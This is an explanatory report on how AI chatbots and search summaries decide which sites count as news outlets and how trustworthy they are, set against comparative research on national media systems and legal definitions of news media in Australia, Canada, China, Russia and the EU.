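# How AI systems decide what counts as news in different national media systems

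## How AI systems choose and label news sources

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the AI summaries that appear above many search results, answer questions about current events. They search the web, select documents and use them to write a reply, usually with links. The part that writes the reply is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. The software also has to determine which sites are news outlets and how far to trust each one. This step, called source classification, assigns a site to a category (news or not, reliable or not, state-run or not) that affects whether and how the system uses it. A news outlet is, loosely, an organisation or person that regularly publishes reports of current events.

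Most schemes for rating news sites began in the United States, with American newspapers and broadcasters in mind. Much of the world's news comes from party newspapers, state broadcasters and reporters who can attend official briefings only through a press club, an association that controls access. An outlet of this kind may fail an American test of good journalism even when it is the only one with a reporter at an event.

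### How many people get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveys news audiences in 48 countries and territories every year. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use doubled in Spain, South Korea (to 14%) and Greece (to 12%), but did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report, traces most of the growth to parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and to Southern and Eastern Europe. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

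The Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 15% of American adults get news from chatbots often or sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 adults in late August 2026. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found no such rise in the United States, but it counts weekly use, whereas Pew lets people judge for themselves what "sometimes" means and asked later in the year. By either measure, chatbots are a minor channel for news. 65% of American adults never get news from them, and 70% get news from search engines at least sometimes. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, put the share using chatbots for election information at 8% in October.

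Figures on chatbot use understate how many people read news selected by AI, because search engines now write summaries too. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Not all of these summaries concern news. Google turns them off for some news searches, mainly on breaking stories, but shows them for background questions about the same events.

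A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, the Reuters Institute found. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a reader in Manchester asks a chatbot, in English, whether the opposition in Norland has accepted the result of Sunday's election. Norland is an imaginary country whose news is mostly in Norlandic. The question passes through a retrieval pipeline, the steps by which an AI system finds, ranks, filters and cites documents before or while it writes an answer. Yang (2025) describes the typical design in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* as an LLM combined with a web search engine, and calls the mechanisms opaque. Products differ in detail, but the main steps are these.

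Before anyone asks about Norland, a program called a crawler has followed links across the web and copied pages into a search index, which supplies the results. A page outside the index cannot appear in the answer. Pages can be missing because the publisher blocks the crawler, the article is behind a paywall, or the crawler seldom visits small foreign sites. A crawler that returns once a week is of little use on election night.

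The LLM usually turns the user's question into one or more search queries. If it writes them only in English, the search will mostly return foreign news agencies and the Norland outlets that can afford an English edition, which may well include the state broadcaster. Yang cites an audit by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, conducted before Taiwan's 2024 election, which found that Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources in every language they tested.

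The search engine scores and ranks the pages it has found. The score can reflect how well a page matches the words and meaning of the query, how recent the page is, how many other sites link to it, and an estimate of how trustworthy the page's own site is. A page's position matters a great deal because the LLM will read only a small part of the search results.

**Filtering.** The system then drops spam, blocked sites and near-duplicates. If a foreign agency has rewritten a report from a Norland daily, the system may keep the agency's version and drop the daily's original.

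The surviving passages go into the LLM's prompt, normally with the name or address of each site. In this example, an agency reports that the opposition candidate has conceded, while a Norlandic paper reports that he conceded the presidency but disputes the count in two districts. The LLM has to weigh one report against the other or include both.

**Writing and citing.** The LLM writes the reply, and the system adds links. A system can read twenty pages and cite four, so the links don't show everything that shaped the answer. The system can also cite the wrong page for a claim.

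### Where classification enters

Source classification can act at four points in this sequence, and the same judgement about an outlet has quite different effects at each.

The bluntest method is admission, which determines the sources a system can use at all. If a Norland daily is excluded at this stage, no later step can restore it. An operator can keep a site out of the index or use an allowlist, which limits the system to listed sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has built a chatbot that uses an allowlist. The Pew Research Center's description at the launch said the chatbot compiles news only from sources that NewsGuard has rated as reliable, links to them prominently and shares revenue with the publishers. A system's sources can also be limited without anyone drawing up a list for the purpose. In one experiment that Yang describes, researchers connected an OpenAI model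 to a news API, a service that supplies articles to other software, so the model could draw only on publishers the service carried.

Weighting sources in the ranking is gentler than using an allowlist, and harder to notice. The operator can add a credibility rating, a score or label meant to show how far a whole outlet's reporting can be trusted. In a simple made-up rule, a page's score is its relevance multiplied by its site's trust rating. The Norland daily's report answers the question exactly and gets 0.9 for relevance, but its site has a trust rating of 0.5, so it scores 0.45. The agency's shorter report gets 0.6 for relevance and 0.9 for trust, so it scores 0.54 and ranks higher, although it is less informative. If the system passes on only a few top pages and the daily's report is not among them, the effect is the same as leaving the daily off an allowlist, and the operator may never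 learn of it.

An LLM also has a model prior, an estimate of an outlet's trustworthiness formed in training, before it reads any article. The prior matters when the LLM reads two conflicting passages and its training included information about one of the sites. The estimate isn't written down, so an editor who thinks it unfair has no entry to contest. It is probably least reliable for outlets that few people, or only foreigners, have written about.

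The last step is the label shown to the user. This can be an icon, a note such as "state media", or a few words in the answer itself ("according to a pro-government daily"). The article remains available, so a reader who distrusts the label can open it, but many won't. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. By these rounded figures, a little under half of chatbot news users click through regularly, and people tend to overstate such habits. The rest learn little about where the news came from beyond the outlet's name and label. Those who do click are more likely than search or social media users to be checking the facts or the source.

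An operator that uses one rating at several of these points repeats any mistake in it.

### Four questions behind one label

Words such as "reliable" and "state media" look like answers to a single question. They often merge four:

- Is this a news outlet?
- Is it accurate?
- Who controls it?
- Whose side does it take?

Different labels for a news source require different evidence. Regular reports of current events help show whether a site is a news outlet. Checking its accuracy means comparing many of its stories with what happened. Its owners, budget and appointments show who controls it. To learn which side it takes, someone has to read it or find out who its readers are.

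The *Harbour Daily* is an invented paper in Norland's second city. It employs thirty reporters and comes out six days a week, so it is plainly a news outlet. Outsiders who check its court reports and election counts find them accurate, and it prints corrections. The city government owns it and covers its losses, and the mayor picks the editor. The mayor belongs to the national opposition, which the front page favours on most days.

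"State-run" accurately describes who owns the *Harbour Daily*, but the reader in Manchester would almost certainly take it to mean that the paper speaks for Norland's national government, which the paper attacks every day. "Reliable" is fair to its election counts, but it would encourage the reader to accept the paper's account of why the opposition disputes two districts, a dispute in which the mayor's party has an interest. Even when what it prints is accurate, the paper leaves out subjects such as the port contracts that the mayor awards. A system that used the paper well would rely on it for the local count, and would tell the reader about the mayor's connection to the paper when quoting it on the dispute.

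A source can also be reliable without being a news outlet. Norland's electoral commission, for example, publishes the official results on its own state-run site, which is impartial and accurate to the last vote. An AI system restricted to news outlets would exclude this original record of the count.

Researchers who study AI search already need a separate list for almost every one of these questions. Yang examined 366,087 citations from 12 AI search models, pointing to 83,533 different web domains. He identified 1,795 of these domains as news outlets by matching them against a list merged from several directories and rating services. For quality, he used ratings that other researchers had combined from several sources, which covered only 1,283 of the 1,795 outlets. For political leaning, he used a score based on which American voters share an outlet's links on Twitter, from −1 for outlets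 shared mainly by Democrats to +1 for those shared mainly by Republicans. This score is sensible for an American newspaper, but for the *Harbour Daily* it would measure which Americans share its articles, not how the paper relates to Norland's parties. He had no list of who controls each outlet because his questions didn't require one.

### Two kinds of error

A system can wrongly exclude a real news outlet. It can also wrongly admit a site that is not a news outlet or that deceives its readers.

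When a chatbot excludes a news outlet, the outlet loses readers and, if the chatbot shares revenue with the publishers it uses, money. The user gets a less complete answer that relies on foreign accounts, and what foreigners read about the people the outlet covers leaves out those people's version of events. Hardly any of those affected will find out, because an answer does not list the sources it lacks.

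Wrongly accepting a site as a news source harms users, who may believe something false and vote or spend money because of it. It also harms anyone the false report accuses, and the genuine newspaper whose name or design a fake site has copied. The error embarrasses the company behind the AI system too, because it leaves a link that a journalist or rival can point to publicly. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Wrongly accepted sources can explain only some of that, since an LLM can also misreport an accurate article, and users can be mistaken about what is inaccurate.

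Companies therefore have a reason to worry more about admitting bad outlets than excluding good ones, and to filter strictly. The results then depend largely on how they treat outlets they know nothing about. In Yang's data, 512 news outlets had no quality rating, and they received about 19% of the news citations, or some 6,300 links. A system that treated unrated outlets as unreliable would have excluded all 512, including the good ones, while one that treated them as acceptable would have admitted them all unchecked. Moving the rating cut-off only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better information about each outlet.

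The harm from wrongly excluding a news source also depends on the country. If fifty newsrooms cover an election independently, leaving one out can have little effect on an AI system's answer. If a country has only a state broadcaster, two party papers and one independent site, leaving out any of them can remove a whole side of the story.

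## How national media systems differ

A country's media system is the set of outlets, owners, laws and professional habits through which it gets its news. Who reads a newspaper, who funds it and what its staff consider fair all depend on this system. Many researchers who compare media systems start from the scheme in Hallin and Mancini's *Comparing Media Systems* (2004).

In the early 1980s, Daniel Hallin, an American, and Paolo Mancini, an Italian, compared television news in their two countries. They were surprised to find that American bulletins were more interpretive, even though American journalism prided itself on objectivity. Their book covers 18 democracies: the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, excluding very small countries such as Luxembourg. They chose similar countries so that fewer things would vary at once. They worked mainly from published research, and they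 present their account of how politics shaped each country's press as hypotheses rather than tested results.

### Four dimensions

**The mass press.** Mass-circulation newspapers developed in some countries but not others in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 2000, Norwegian papers sold 720 copies per 1,000 adults and Greek papers 78. Hallin and Mancini know of no country that missed this period and developed a mass press later, even where literacy caught up. Southern European papers address a small, educated, politically active public, and much of their content is debate within the elite. Northern European papers carry politics to people who may have little interest in it. Where few people read a paper, most rely on television. In 2001, 65% of Greeks watched television news every day and 13% read a newspaper. An AI system that reads mostly newspaper sites would have captured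 far less of the news Greeks followed than of the news Norwegians followed.

**Political parallelism** is the degree to which outlets align with parties or political camps. It was strongest in early twentieth-century Denmark, where each town had four newspapers, one for each major party. Today the ties are usually looser. In Germany the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* is right of centre and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* left of centre, but neither belongs to a party.

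**Professionalism.** Hallin and Mancini consider journalists professional when fellow journalists direct their work, when they share standards such as protecting confidential sources, and when they see the job as a public service. Professionalism is weak where parties, politicians or businessmen use an outlet to intervene in politics, which Hallin and Mancini call instrumentalization. They cite a survey by Donsbach and Patterson in which 27% of Italian journalists, but only 7% of German ones, called pressure from management important in their work. Certification is a poor guide to professionalism. Italy is the only one of the 18 countries that requires journalists to pass an examination and join an official order, yet Hallin and Mancini rate Italian professionalism as particularly low.

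**The role of the state** covers laws, subsidies, ownership and, above all, public broadcasting. Denmark's public broadcasters received about 105 ecu (the forerunner of the euro) per head in 1997, and Italy's 49. Scandinavian governments also subsidise newspapers and still protect their freedom, so state money does not necessarily mean a weak or obedient press.

### Three models

Hallin and Mancini found that certain positions on these dimensions tend to occur together, and they described three such combinations.

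In the **liberal model** (the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland), market forces dominate the media. A typical example is the daily paper of a mid-sized American city. It earns its money from advertising and sales, and it belongs to a company that wants readers from both parties. Its reporters write in a neutral tone, and opinion appears on a separate page. British national papers fit this description poorly because most openly take sides.

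The **democratic corporatist model** is named for the practice of including unions, employers and churches in government decisions. It covers Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Scandinavia and Finland. A typical example is a Scandinavian town paper that was founded by a party or labour movement a century ago and is read by much of the town. Readers know its political leaning, but its editors would refuse instructions from the party, and a press council hears complaints against it.

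In the **polarized pluralist model** (Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and, less neatly, France), there are many parties with widely differing politics, and the media have close ties to them. A typical newspaper is a national daily for educated city readers, with a lot of commentary. Such papers have seldom made money, and political or business backers with their own interests may cover the losses. Readers know a paper's politics and choose it partly for them.

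Countries fit these models only roughly. Belgium, France and Ireland each sold between 187 and 191 newspapers per 1,000 adults in 2000, but they belong to three different models. Hallin and Mancini call Britain a mix of liberal and democratic corporatist, and France a mix of democratic corporatist and polarized pluralist.

### How the liberal model became the norm

Before 2004 the standard work was *Four Theories of the Press* (1956), by the Americans Siebert, Peterson and Schramm. Writing during the Cold War, they sorted the world's press largely by its distance from one ideal, a neutral watchdog free of the state. Hallin and Mancini argue that the three examined the principles each system professed but neglected how newspapers worked in practice. Later American researchers often judged poorer countries' media by the same ideal and took departures from it as signs of underdevelopment.

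Politics also helped spread the Anglo-American model of journalism, as the American government and press campaigned abroad for their idea of a free press in the early Cold War. Journalism schools teach what journalism should be, so an ideal was useful to them. Scholars wrote far more about the Anglo-American model than about any other, so journalists elsewhere often lacked words to describe their own work. Hallin and Mancini observe that reporters in Italy and Spain profess neutrality while working in a tradition of advocacy.

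Hallin and Mancini reject the use of the liberal model to judge other media systems, mainly because it merges professionalism and neutrality, which vary separately. One example is *The Jerusalem Post*, an Israeli daily long owned by institutions linked to the Labor party. A Canadian company, Hollinger, bought it in 1989 and tried to impose its own political line. The editor, Erwin Frenkel, and thirty other journalists resigned. Frenkel's farewell column defended editors' independence and called journalism a public trust, as an American editor might have done. But he also wrote that every newspaper has its own character and tells the story of the present from its own point of view. For him, independence protected the paper's judgement, which did not have to be neutral. Much of Northern Europe also combined party-linked papers with strong professional standards for most of the twentieth century.

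Hallin and Mancini also do not think that a model that works in one country would work in another. They doubt that neutral commercial journalism would have been credible in the Italy of the 1970s, where politics was deeply divided by ideology. They still want to know which arrangements produce diverse, independent, accurate and complete news, but they expect the answer to depend on the country. Their argument is strongest against treating partisanship as proof of poor journalism. It is weaker as a defense of partisan papers controlled by an owner, because journalists there lack independence as well as neutrality.

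### Extensions and statistical tests

The book set off what Meyen, a media researcher who has built his own worldwide typology, calls "a flood of follow-up studies". Hallin and Mancini edited one of them, *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World* (2012), with chapters on Israel, Poland, the Baltic states, Brazil, South Africa, Russia, China and the Arab world. The discussion exposed a weakness in the polarized pluralist model. It had become a catch-all category, so that a country with low newspaper sales and politicised media was grouped with Italy and Spain whatever its history. Some scholars also suspected that the model implicitly ranked the countries in it as inferior. Hallin and Mancini answered that researchers should not apply the three models mechanically to new countries, but should keep the dimensions and adapt them, for instance by giving the state and civil society more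 weight in Eastern Europe.

Other researchers used measurement instead of description to compare media systems. In *Hallin and Mancini Revisited*, Brüggemann, Engesser and colleagues converted the framework into standardised indicators and found four types of Western media system instead of three. In *Rethinking Hallin and Mancini Beyond the West*, Castro Herrero, Humprecht and colleagues (2017) tested and added to its dimensions using national data from 11 EU members in Central and Eastern Europe.

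The widest of these tests, *Media systems in the digital age*, covers 30 countries and adds indicators such as online news use and media freedom. It uses cluster analysis, which groups countries with similar scores without defining the groups in advance. Of the three resulting clusters, two match the democratic corporatist and polarized pluralist models, and a "hybrid" cluster lies between them. According to the study, the liberal model has "vanished".

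The results of cluster analysis depend on the choice of indicators and countries, so the exact number of types deserves little weight. The contrast between a well-supported press and a politicised one has held up better, and the dimensions have lasted better than the models. The liberal press is not a distinct group in this sample, which is a problem for treating it as the normal case.

In *Building Empirical Typologies with QCA*, Castro-Herrero, Engesser and Brüggemann use a technique that separates clear examples of a type from border cases. This is more useful for source classification than assigning every country to a single type, because a system could record that a country is a border case.

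### How journalists see their own role

All these tests use sales figures, laws and budgets to describe countries. The Worlds of Journalism Study, an international network of researchers, surveys journalists instead. Its researchers interviewed more than 27,500 journalists in 67 countries for the second wave (2012–16) and collected answers from 32,354 in 75 countries for the third, mostly between 2021 and 2025. According to Lauerer and Grünewald's *WJS3 Methodology*, national teams chose news organisations at random or systematically, then chose journalists within them and gave them a shared questionnaire. About two-thirds answered online.

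The samples are uneven. Response rates were at least 50% in 33 countries but below 10% in nine, including the United States (8%) and Britain (7%). Nine national samples, including Ukraine's and Hungary's, were too small to meet the project's standard and carry a warning. France, Greece, Russia and Japan did not take part.

Hanitzsch, Hamada and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Journalistic Roles*, combined some of the answers into four roles:

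- monitorial: inform voters and scrutinise those in power
- collaborative: support government policy and present leaders favourably
- interventionist: push for social change or influence opinion
- accommodative: entertain and offer advice for daily life

Some people agree with almost any questionnaire item, so the researchers scored each role relative to a country's average across all four roles. The monitorial role scored highest worldwide, at 0.48, and the collaborative role lowest, at −0.84. Denmark had the highest monitorial score (1.31), followed by Canada (1.29). China (−0.58) and the United Arab Emirates (−0.83) had the lowest, and they were the only two countries where journalists rated the collaborative role above their own average. China's collaborative score rose from 0.07 to 0.76 between the second and third waves.

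The results for individual questions are less familiar. The table shows the national averages that Hanitzsch and colleagues report for three of them, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

| Country | Be a detached observer | Monitor and scrutinise those in power | Counteract disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.80 | 4.05 | 4.24 |
| Britain | 3.93 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
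| Germany | 4.16 | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| Italy | 4.41 | 3.60 | 4.48 |
| Spain | 4.59 | 4.33 | 4.70 |
| Israel | 3.04 | 4.23 | 4.53 |
| China | 3.43 | 2.93 | 4.50 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.67 | 2.32 | 4.13 |

Journalists in Italy and Spain rate detachment more highly than those in the United States or Britain, even though it is supposedly the mark of the liberal model. Either reporting in Italy and Spain has changed since 2004, or journalists there profess a norm that their papers do not follow, as Hallin and Mancini said of both countries. A survey of attitudes is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

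The Israeli and Emirati rows matter more because they show that journalists can keep a detached tone while refusing to question the government, or ask hard questions in an engaged tone. Israeli journalists report caring little about detachment and a great deal about scrutinising power, while those in the Emirates report the opposite. These are uncorrected averages, and national habits in answering surveys will account for some of the differences, but such habits can't easily explain a gap of more than two points between answers from the same people.

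Nearly everyone wants to fight disinformation, but they may mean partly different things by the word. A reporter in Madrid may think first of false claims by politicians, while a reporter at a Chinese party paper may think first of claims that the party has declared false.

Journalists' views about knowledge also vary, although the Worlds of Journalism Study's *Journalistic Epistemologies* reports that journalists in nearly all countries agree that facts need interpretation. Godler and Reich's *News Cultures or Epistemic Cultures*, a study of 18,248 journalists in 62 countries, found that reporters' freedom is related to their beliefs about knowledge and reality. This suggests that part of what looks like national culture is a response to pressure, and could change quickly if the pressure did.

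### Objections to the scheme

Scholars disagree about whether whole countries are the right units for comparing media systems. Hallin and Mancini themselves describe separate journalistic cultures in British tabloids, quality papers and broadcasting. Language splits Belgium and Switzerland into separate media markets. Critics add that owners, channels and websites now cross borders, so a media system no longer matches one state. Defenders reply that laws, parties and languages are still mostly national. Hallin and Mancini say their models are simplified types meant to show which characteristics go together, and that sorting individual countries was never the main purpose.

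That reply works for a historian but doesn't help an AI company that wants a starting score for an outlet it knows nothing about. A single score for "British media" would rate a tabloid the same as the BBC.

Some media systems are hybrids. Brazilian newspapers borrowed the American model without the market economy and political culture in which it had developed. Poland moved towards Western media after communism but kept using public broadcasting as a political instrument. Katrin Voltmer, a contributor to the 2012 volume, argued that such mixtures are not a stage on the way to the liberal model, because imported practices have to adapt to each place. Hallin and Mancini had expected commercial pressure to bring Western European media closer to the liberal model, though they saw limits to this convergence. The 30-country study fits Voltmer's account better, since its new cluster is a mixture.

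**Digital outlets.** The 2004 book is about newspapers and broadcasters. Later studies have added online news use, but that measures audiences more than newsrooms. *Executive Summary*, Tandoc, Nicoletti and Blanco-Herrero's overview of the third Worlds of Journalism wave, reports that about one journalist in five works for an outlet that began online. Such outlets are more common where the press is less free, perhaps because censors find them harder to control. The survey counts only people who earn at least half their income from journalism or spend at least half their working time on it, so it would exclude a teacher who runs her town's only independent news page in the evenings.

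**Authoritarian states.** The scheme assumes competing parties, and all 18 of its countries were democracies in 2004. Political parallelism loses its meaning under one-party rule. If every paper follows the ruling party, the press mirrors the party system perfectly but represents no political division. Researchers could reasonably adapt the dimensions and give the state more weight, but the need to do so implies that the original models explain little about China or the Emirates. The Worlds of Journalism scores are a better guide to such countries, though journalists there may not feel free to answer frankly.

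### Which signs of quality travel

Journalists almost everywhere agree on some standards of good journalism. Tandoc and colleagues found strong support for checking facts across the 75 countries, and nearly all journalists rejected taking money from sources. A classifier can assess outlets in any country on whether their reports are accurate and whether people can pay for coverage, though these questions take the most work to answer.

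Other signs, such as the separation of news from opinion, belong mainly to the liberal tradition. In the project's earlier surveys, journalists in all regions valued factual reliability but disagreed about how much it matters to separate facts from opinion. A neutral tone, the absence of party ties and private ownership are also poor general tests. A classifier that required them would give a lower score to Adam Michnik's *Gazeta Wyborcza*, the Polish daily that grew out of the Solidarity trade union. Michnik wrote in 1995 that he had always wanted the paper to have a clear line, but that it should also avoid narrow partisanship and make room for different views.

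Most journalists in Europe and North America completely reject advertising presented as news, while those in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa tolerate it more. Tandoc and colleagues link this difference to business pressure. An operator may decide that the practice harms readers everywhere and label it in every country. The label will then fall more often on papers that need the money, and it is little evidence of whether their other reporting, such as court reports, is accurate.

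Journalists' stated values are weaker evidence than what they publish. In more than half of the countries in the third wave, journalists reported censoring themselves. Hallin and Mancini cite research by Curry on communist Poland, where journalists had a strong professional culture, judged each other by their work and resented outside interference. But the state owned their papers, and censors read them before publication. A rating based on those journalists' standards would have been high, but it would not have shown what the papers left out.

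## Rival definitions of a news outlet

Calling anyone who regularly publishes reports of current events a news outlet works well enough in conversation, but a weather bureau does that every hour. Researchers, human rights bodies and governments have tried to be more exact. They go by four different things:

- **content:** whether what someone publishes is news
- **function:** whether a publisher does the work of journalism
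- **legal status:** whether a state has licensed or registered the publisher
- **self-declaration:** whether the publisher declares itself a media outlet and accepts certain duties

Media scholars wrote their definitions to explain editors' choices, the UN to protect people from their own governments when they publish, and the Chinese government to control what websites republish. Nobody wrote these definitions for AI search, and each purpose affects how strict the definition is.

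### By content

Definitions of news based on content usually rely on a list of news values, the qualities that lead editors to choose one event over another. Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge, two Norwegian peace researchers, drew up the best-known list in 1965 from four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Their twelve factors included unexpectedness, closeness to the reader's own culture and a link to powerful countries or people.

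Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, tested the list on three British national dailies and proposed a new one. Under the new list, a story generally has to meet at least one of ten requirements: involve the power elite, involve a celebrity, be entertaining, be surprising, be bad news, be good news, affect many people, be relevant to the audience, follow up an earlier story, or suit the paper's own agenda. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is News?*, revised their list and added items such as exclusivity, drama and how likely people are to share a story.

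An LLM could check articles against a list of news values cheaply and in many languages. But an invented story can fit the list as well as a true one, since a made-up celebrity arrest is also surprising and bad news. The list also describes what British editors choose, so it can't show what editors elsewhere ought to choose. Readers in Leeds and Lagos find different stories relevant, and if fitting the paper's own agenda is a criterion, almost anything a paper prints counts as news.

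News values also classify individual stories rather than publishers. To classify a whole site, a program needs a rule for how many of the site's pages must look like news. Facebook once tried such a rule on sites across an entire country.

### The news blocks in Australia and Canada

In February 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, a law meant to make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. On 18 February Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. The block also emptied Facebook's own page and those of the Bureau of Meteorology, the Queensland and South Australian health departments, Western Australia's fire and emergency service, food banks, and charities that help victims of domestic violence. It was bushfire season, and Covid vaccinations were due to begin within days.

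The company said it had applied a broad definition of news because the bill gave no clear guidance on what counted. It soon restored the official pages, and it restored news on 26 February after the government agreed to amendments. The bill did define news broadly, but this was a weak excuse for blocking a fire service, which could not have qualified for payment. Only registered businesses could claim it, and they had to earn more than A$150,000 a year, follow professional editorial standards and be independent of the people they covered.

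Whistleblowers later told *The Wall Street Journal* that Facebook had set aside its own index of news publishers and used a hastily built classifier, which treated a whole web domain as news if about 60% of what people shared from it looked like news. They alleged that the company blocked too much on purpose to pressure the government. Meta, Facebook's parent company, denied this and called the overblocking a technical error. Either way, the episode shows how badly a content test can work when applied to whole sites. A fire warning is recent, serious and relevant to many people, so it looks like news by almost any list of criteria.

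Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. That August Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there, this time using the Act's definition of a news outlet as an undertaking whose primary purpose is to produce news. Official pages mostly stayed up. Within weeks, wildfires forced about 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife, and residents who could not share links to local reporting posted screenshots. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Google kept its news links and agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

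Meta made fewer embarrassing mistakes in Canada than in Australia because it had a better definition of a news outlet. This did not help readers or publishers, since a company that recognises news more accurately can also exclude it more thoroughly.

### By function

The United Nations Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors the main international treaty on civil and political rights. In General Comment 34 (2011), its guide to the treaty's article on free expression, the Committee called journalism "a function shared by a wide range of actors", including full-time reporters, bloggers and others who publish their own work. The Committee concluded that states may not run general schemes to register or license journalists. It allows accreditation only where journalists need privileged access to a place or event, and only on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

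The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, worked out a test in more detail. In the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2011)7* (2011), "media" covers everyone who helps produce content and spread it to potentially large numbers of people, as long as they keep editorial control or oversight of it. Governments should consider six criteria:

1. **Intent:** the publisher calls itself media, or works as media organisations do.
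2. **Purpose:** it offers regularly updated content meant to inform, entertain or influence public debate.
3. **Editorial control:** it has editors, a policy or a process for choosing content.
4. **Professional standards:** it follows a code of ethics and deals with complaints.
5. **Outreach:** it reaches, or takes steps to reach, a large audience for its field or area.
6. **Public expectation:** people rely on it to be available and trustworthy.

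Some criteria matter more than others. A service that lacks the purpose, editorial control or outreach of media would normally not count as media. A service can count without intent or public expectation, but intent alone is not enough. The Council warned against excluding anyone because of a value judgement about content. Bloggers count if they meet the criteria well enough, but people who only post on social networks do not.

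The Council wrote in 2011 that choosing and arranging content by algorithm can also be evidence of intent, and that editorial processes may be automatic. It had social networks and online games in mind, but under its criteria, a chatbot that selects reports and writes them up as a news summary may itself be a media outlet.

Of the four approaches, defining a news outlet by its function gives an AI company the best test for admitting sources, because no government can withdraw an outlet's status. It also takes the most work, since someone has to look at each publisher. The definition is deliberately broad. A human rights body risks little by protecting a blogger who reports poorly, but a chatbot that relied on the same blogger could mislead thousands of people, so an AI system can safely use a broad definition only if it checks accuracy separately.

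### By legal status

An official register spares an engineer all this judgement, because it gives a yes or a no for each name.

In China, under rules in force since 2017, anyone who provides news online needs a licence, and only official news organisations and companies they control can get one for original reporting. Commercial sites may republish news only from approved sources, on a list published by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2021 list had 1,358 sources, about four times as many as the previous one. It added social media accounts and apps, and included government departments' own publishing platforms. The regulator dropped Caixin, a business news group known for its investigations. Caixin went on reporting, but other sites could no longer republish its work.

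**Russia** reached a similar result through liability. Under a law that took effect in January 2017, a news aggregator with more than a million daily users is liable for the truth of the important public information it carries. It is exempt if it copies the text word for word from an outlet registered with Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator. Yandex, which ran the largest aggregator, responded by keeping unregistered sites out of its top stories. This excluded Meduza, a site founded in Latvia by Russian journalists, without the government having to order its removal.

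Most democracies license broadcasters, partly because frequencies are scarce. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts this where the conditions are reasonable and clear, but it does not accept a general power to refuse permission to print a newspaper. Russia has joined the treaty the Committee oversees, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, while China signed but never ratified it. Private bodies also decide which outlets to admit, including the committees that have chosen outlets for Korean news portals and the reporters' associations that run Japan's press clubs.

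An AI company that operates in China or Russia may have to follow these lists there. If it used them elsewhere, it would impose a government's choices on readers in other countries. The lists are more useful as evidence of government control, because they show which outlets a government is content to see repeated.

### By self-declaration: Article 18

The European Union's Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, lets outlets identify themselves as media services. It defines a media service as one whose main purpose, or that of a separable section, is to provide the general public with programmes or press publications that inform, entertain or educate, under someone's editorial responsibility. The provider must do this as a professional activity. Freelancers can qualify, but most amateur posts, corporate communication and promotional material do not.

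Article 18 uses this definition to protect media outlets from very large online platforms, which can remove posts under their own rules. *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (Pitz, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 post by the German television programme *Monitor* about the terrorist attack in Hanau. Facebook and Instagram removed the post and, according to a brochure by European broadcasters, gave the programme no further information.

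To gain protection, an outlet fills in a form on the platform. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a list of checkboxes, on which the outlet declares that it:

- is a media service provider
- publishes its legal name, its owners and its yearly income from state advertising
- is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties, non-EU countries and any body that a non-EU country controls or finances
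- answers to a media regulator in an EU country, or follows editorial standards overseen by a widely recognised body such as a press council
- publishes no AI-generated content without human review or editorial control

The outlet also gives contact details for itself and the regulator or press council. It need not declare that its reporting is accurate or that it is independent of a commercial owner.

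The platform decides whether to accept an outlet's declaration. Outlets may upload evidence, but a platform should not reject a declaration for lacking it. Platforms can look up owners in public databases. If they have reasonable doubt about an outlet's oversight, for instance because a regulator's public register does not list it, they must ask the regulator or press council. Once that body confirms the outlet's claim, the platform should accept the declaration at once, provided the other points are in order. Fact-checkers and press freedom groups can report false declarations, which the platform should also check with the regulator or press council.

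This procedure is weakest at verifying editorial independence. A regulator can easily confirm that a newspaper is on its register, but it is harder to confirm that ministers don't interfere with the editor's decisions. The Act acknowledges that national regulators often have no powers over the press.

A platform can reject an outlet's declaration only if the outlet fails one of the declared points, not because its posts break the platform's rules. It can cancel an accepted declaration only if the outlet no longer meets those points. In either case, the platform should give reasons, and the outlet can turn to mediation or an out-of-court settlement body.

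A platform can still remove or hide an accepted outlet's posts for breaking the platform's rules, but it must first explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis. The platform then makes the decision itself. It does not have to wait when it acts against illegal content, protects minors or reduces systemic risks such as disinformation. Labels do not count as a restriction of visibility, so a platform can mark an accepted outlet as state media without following this procedure.

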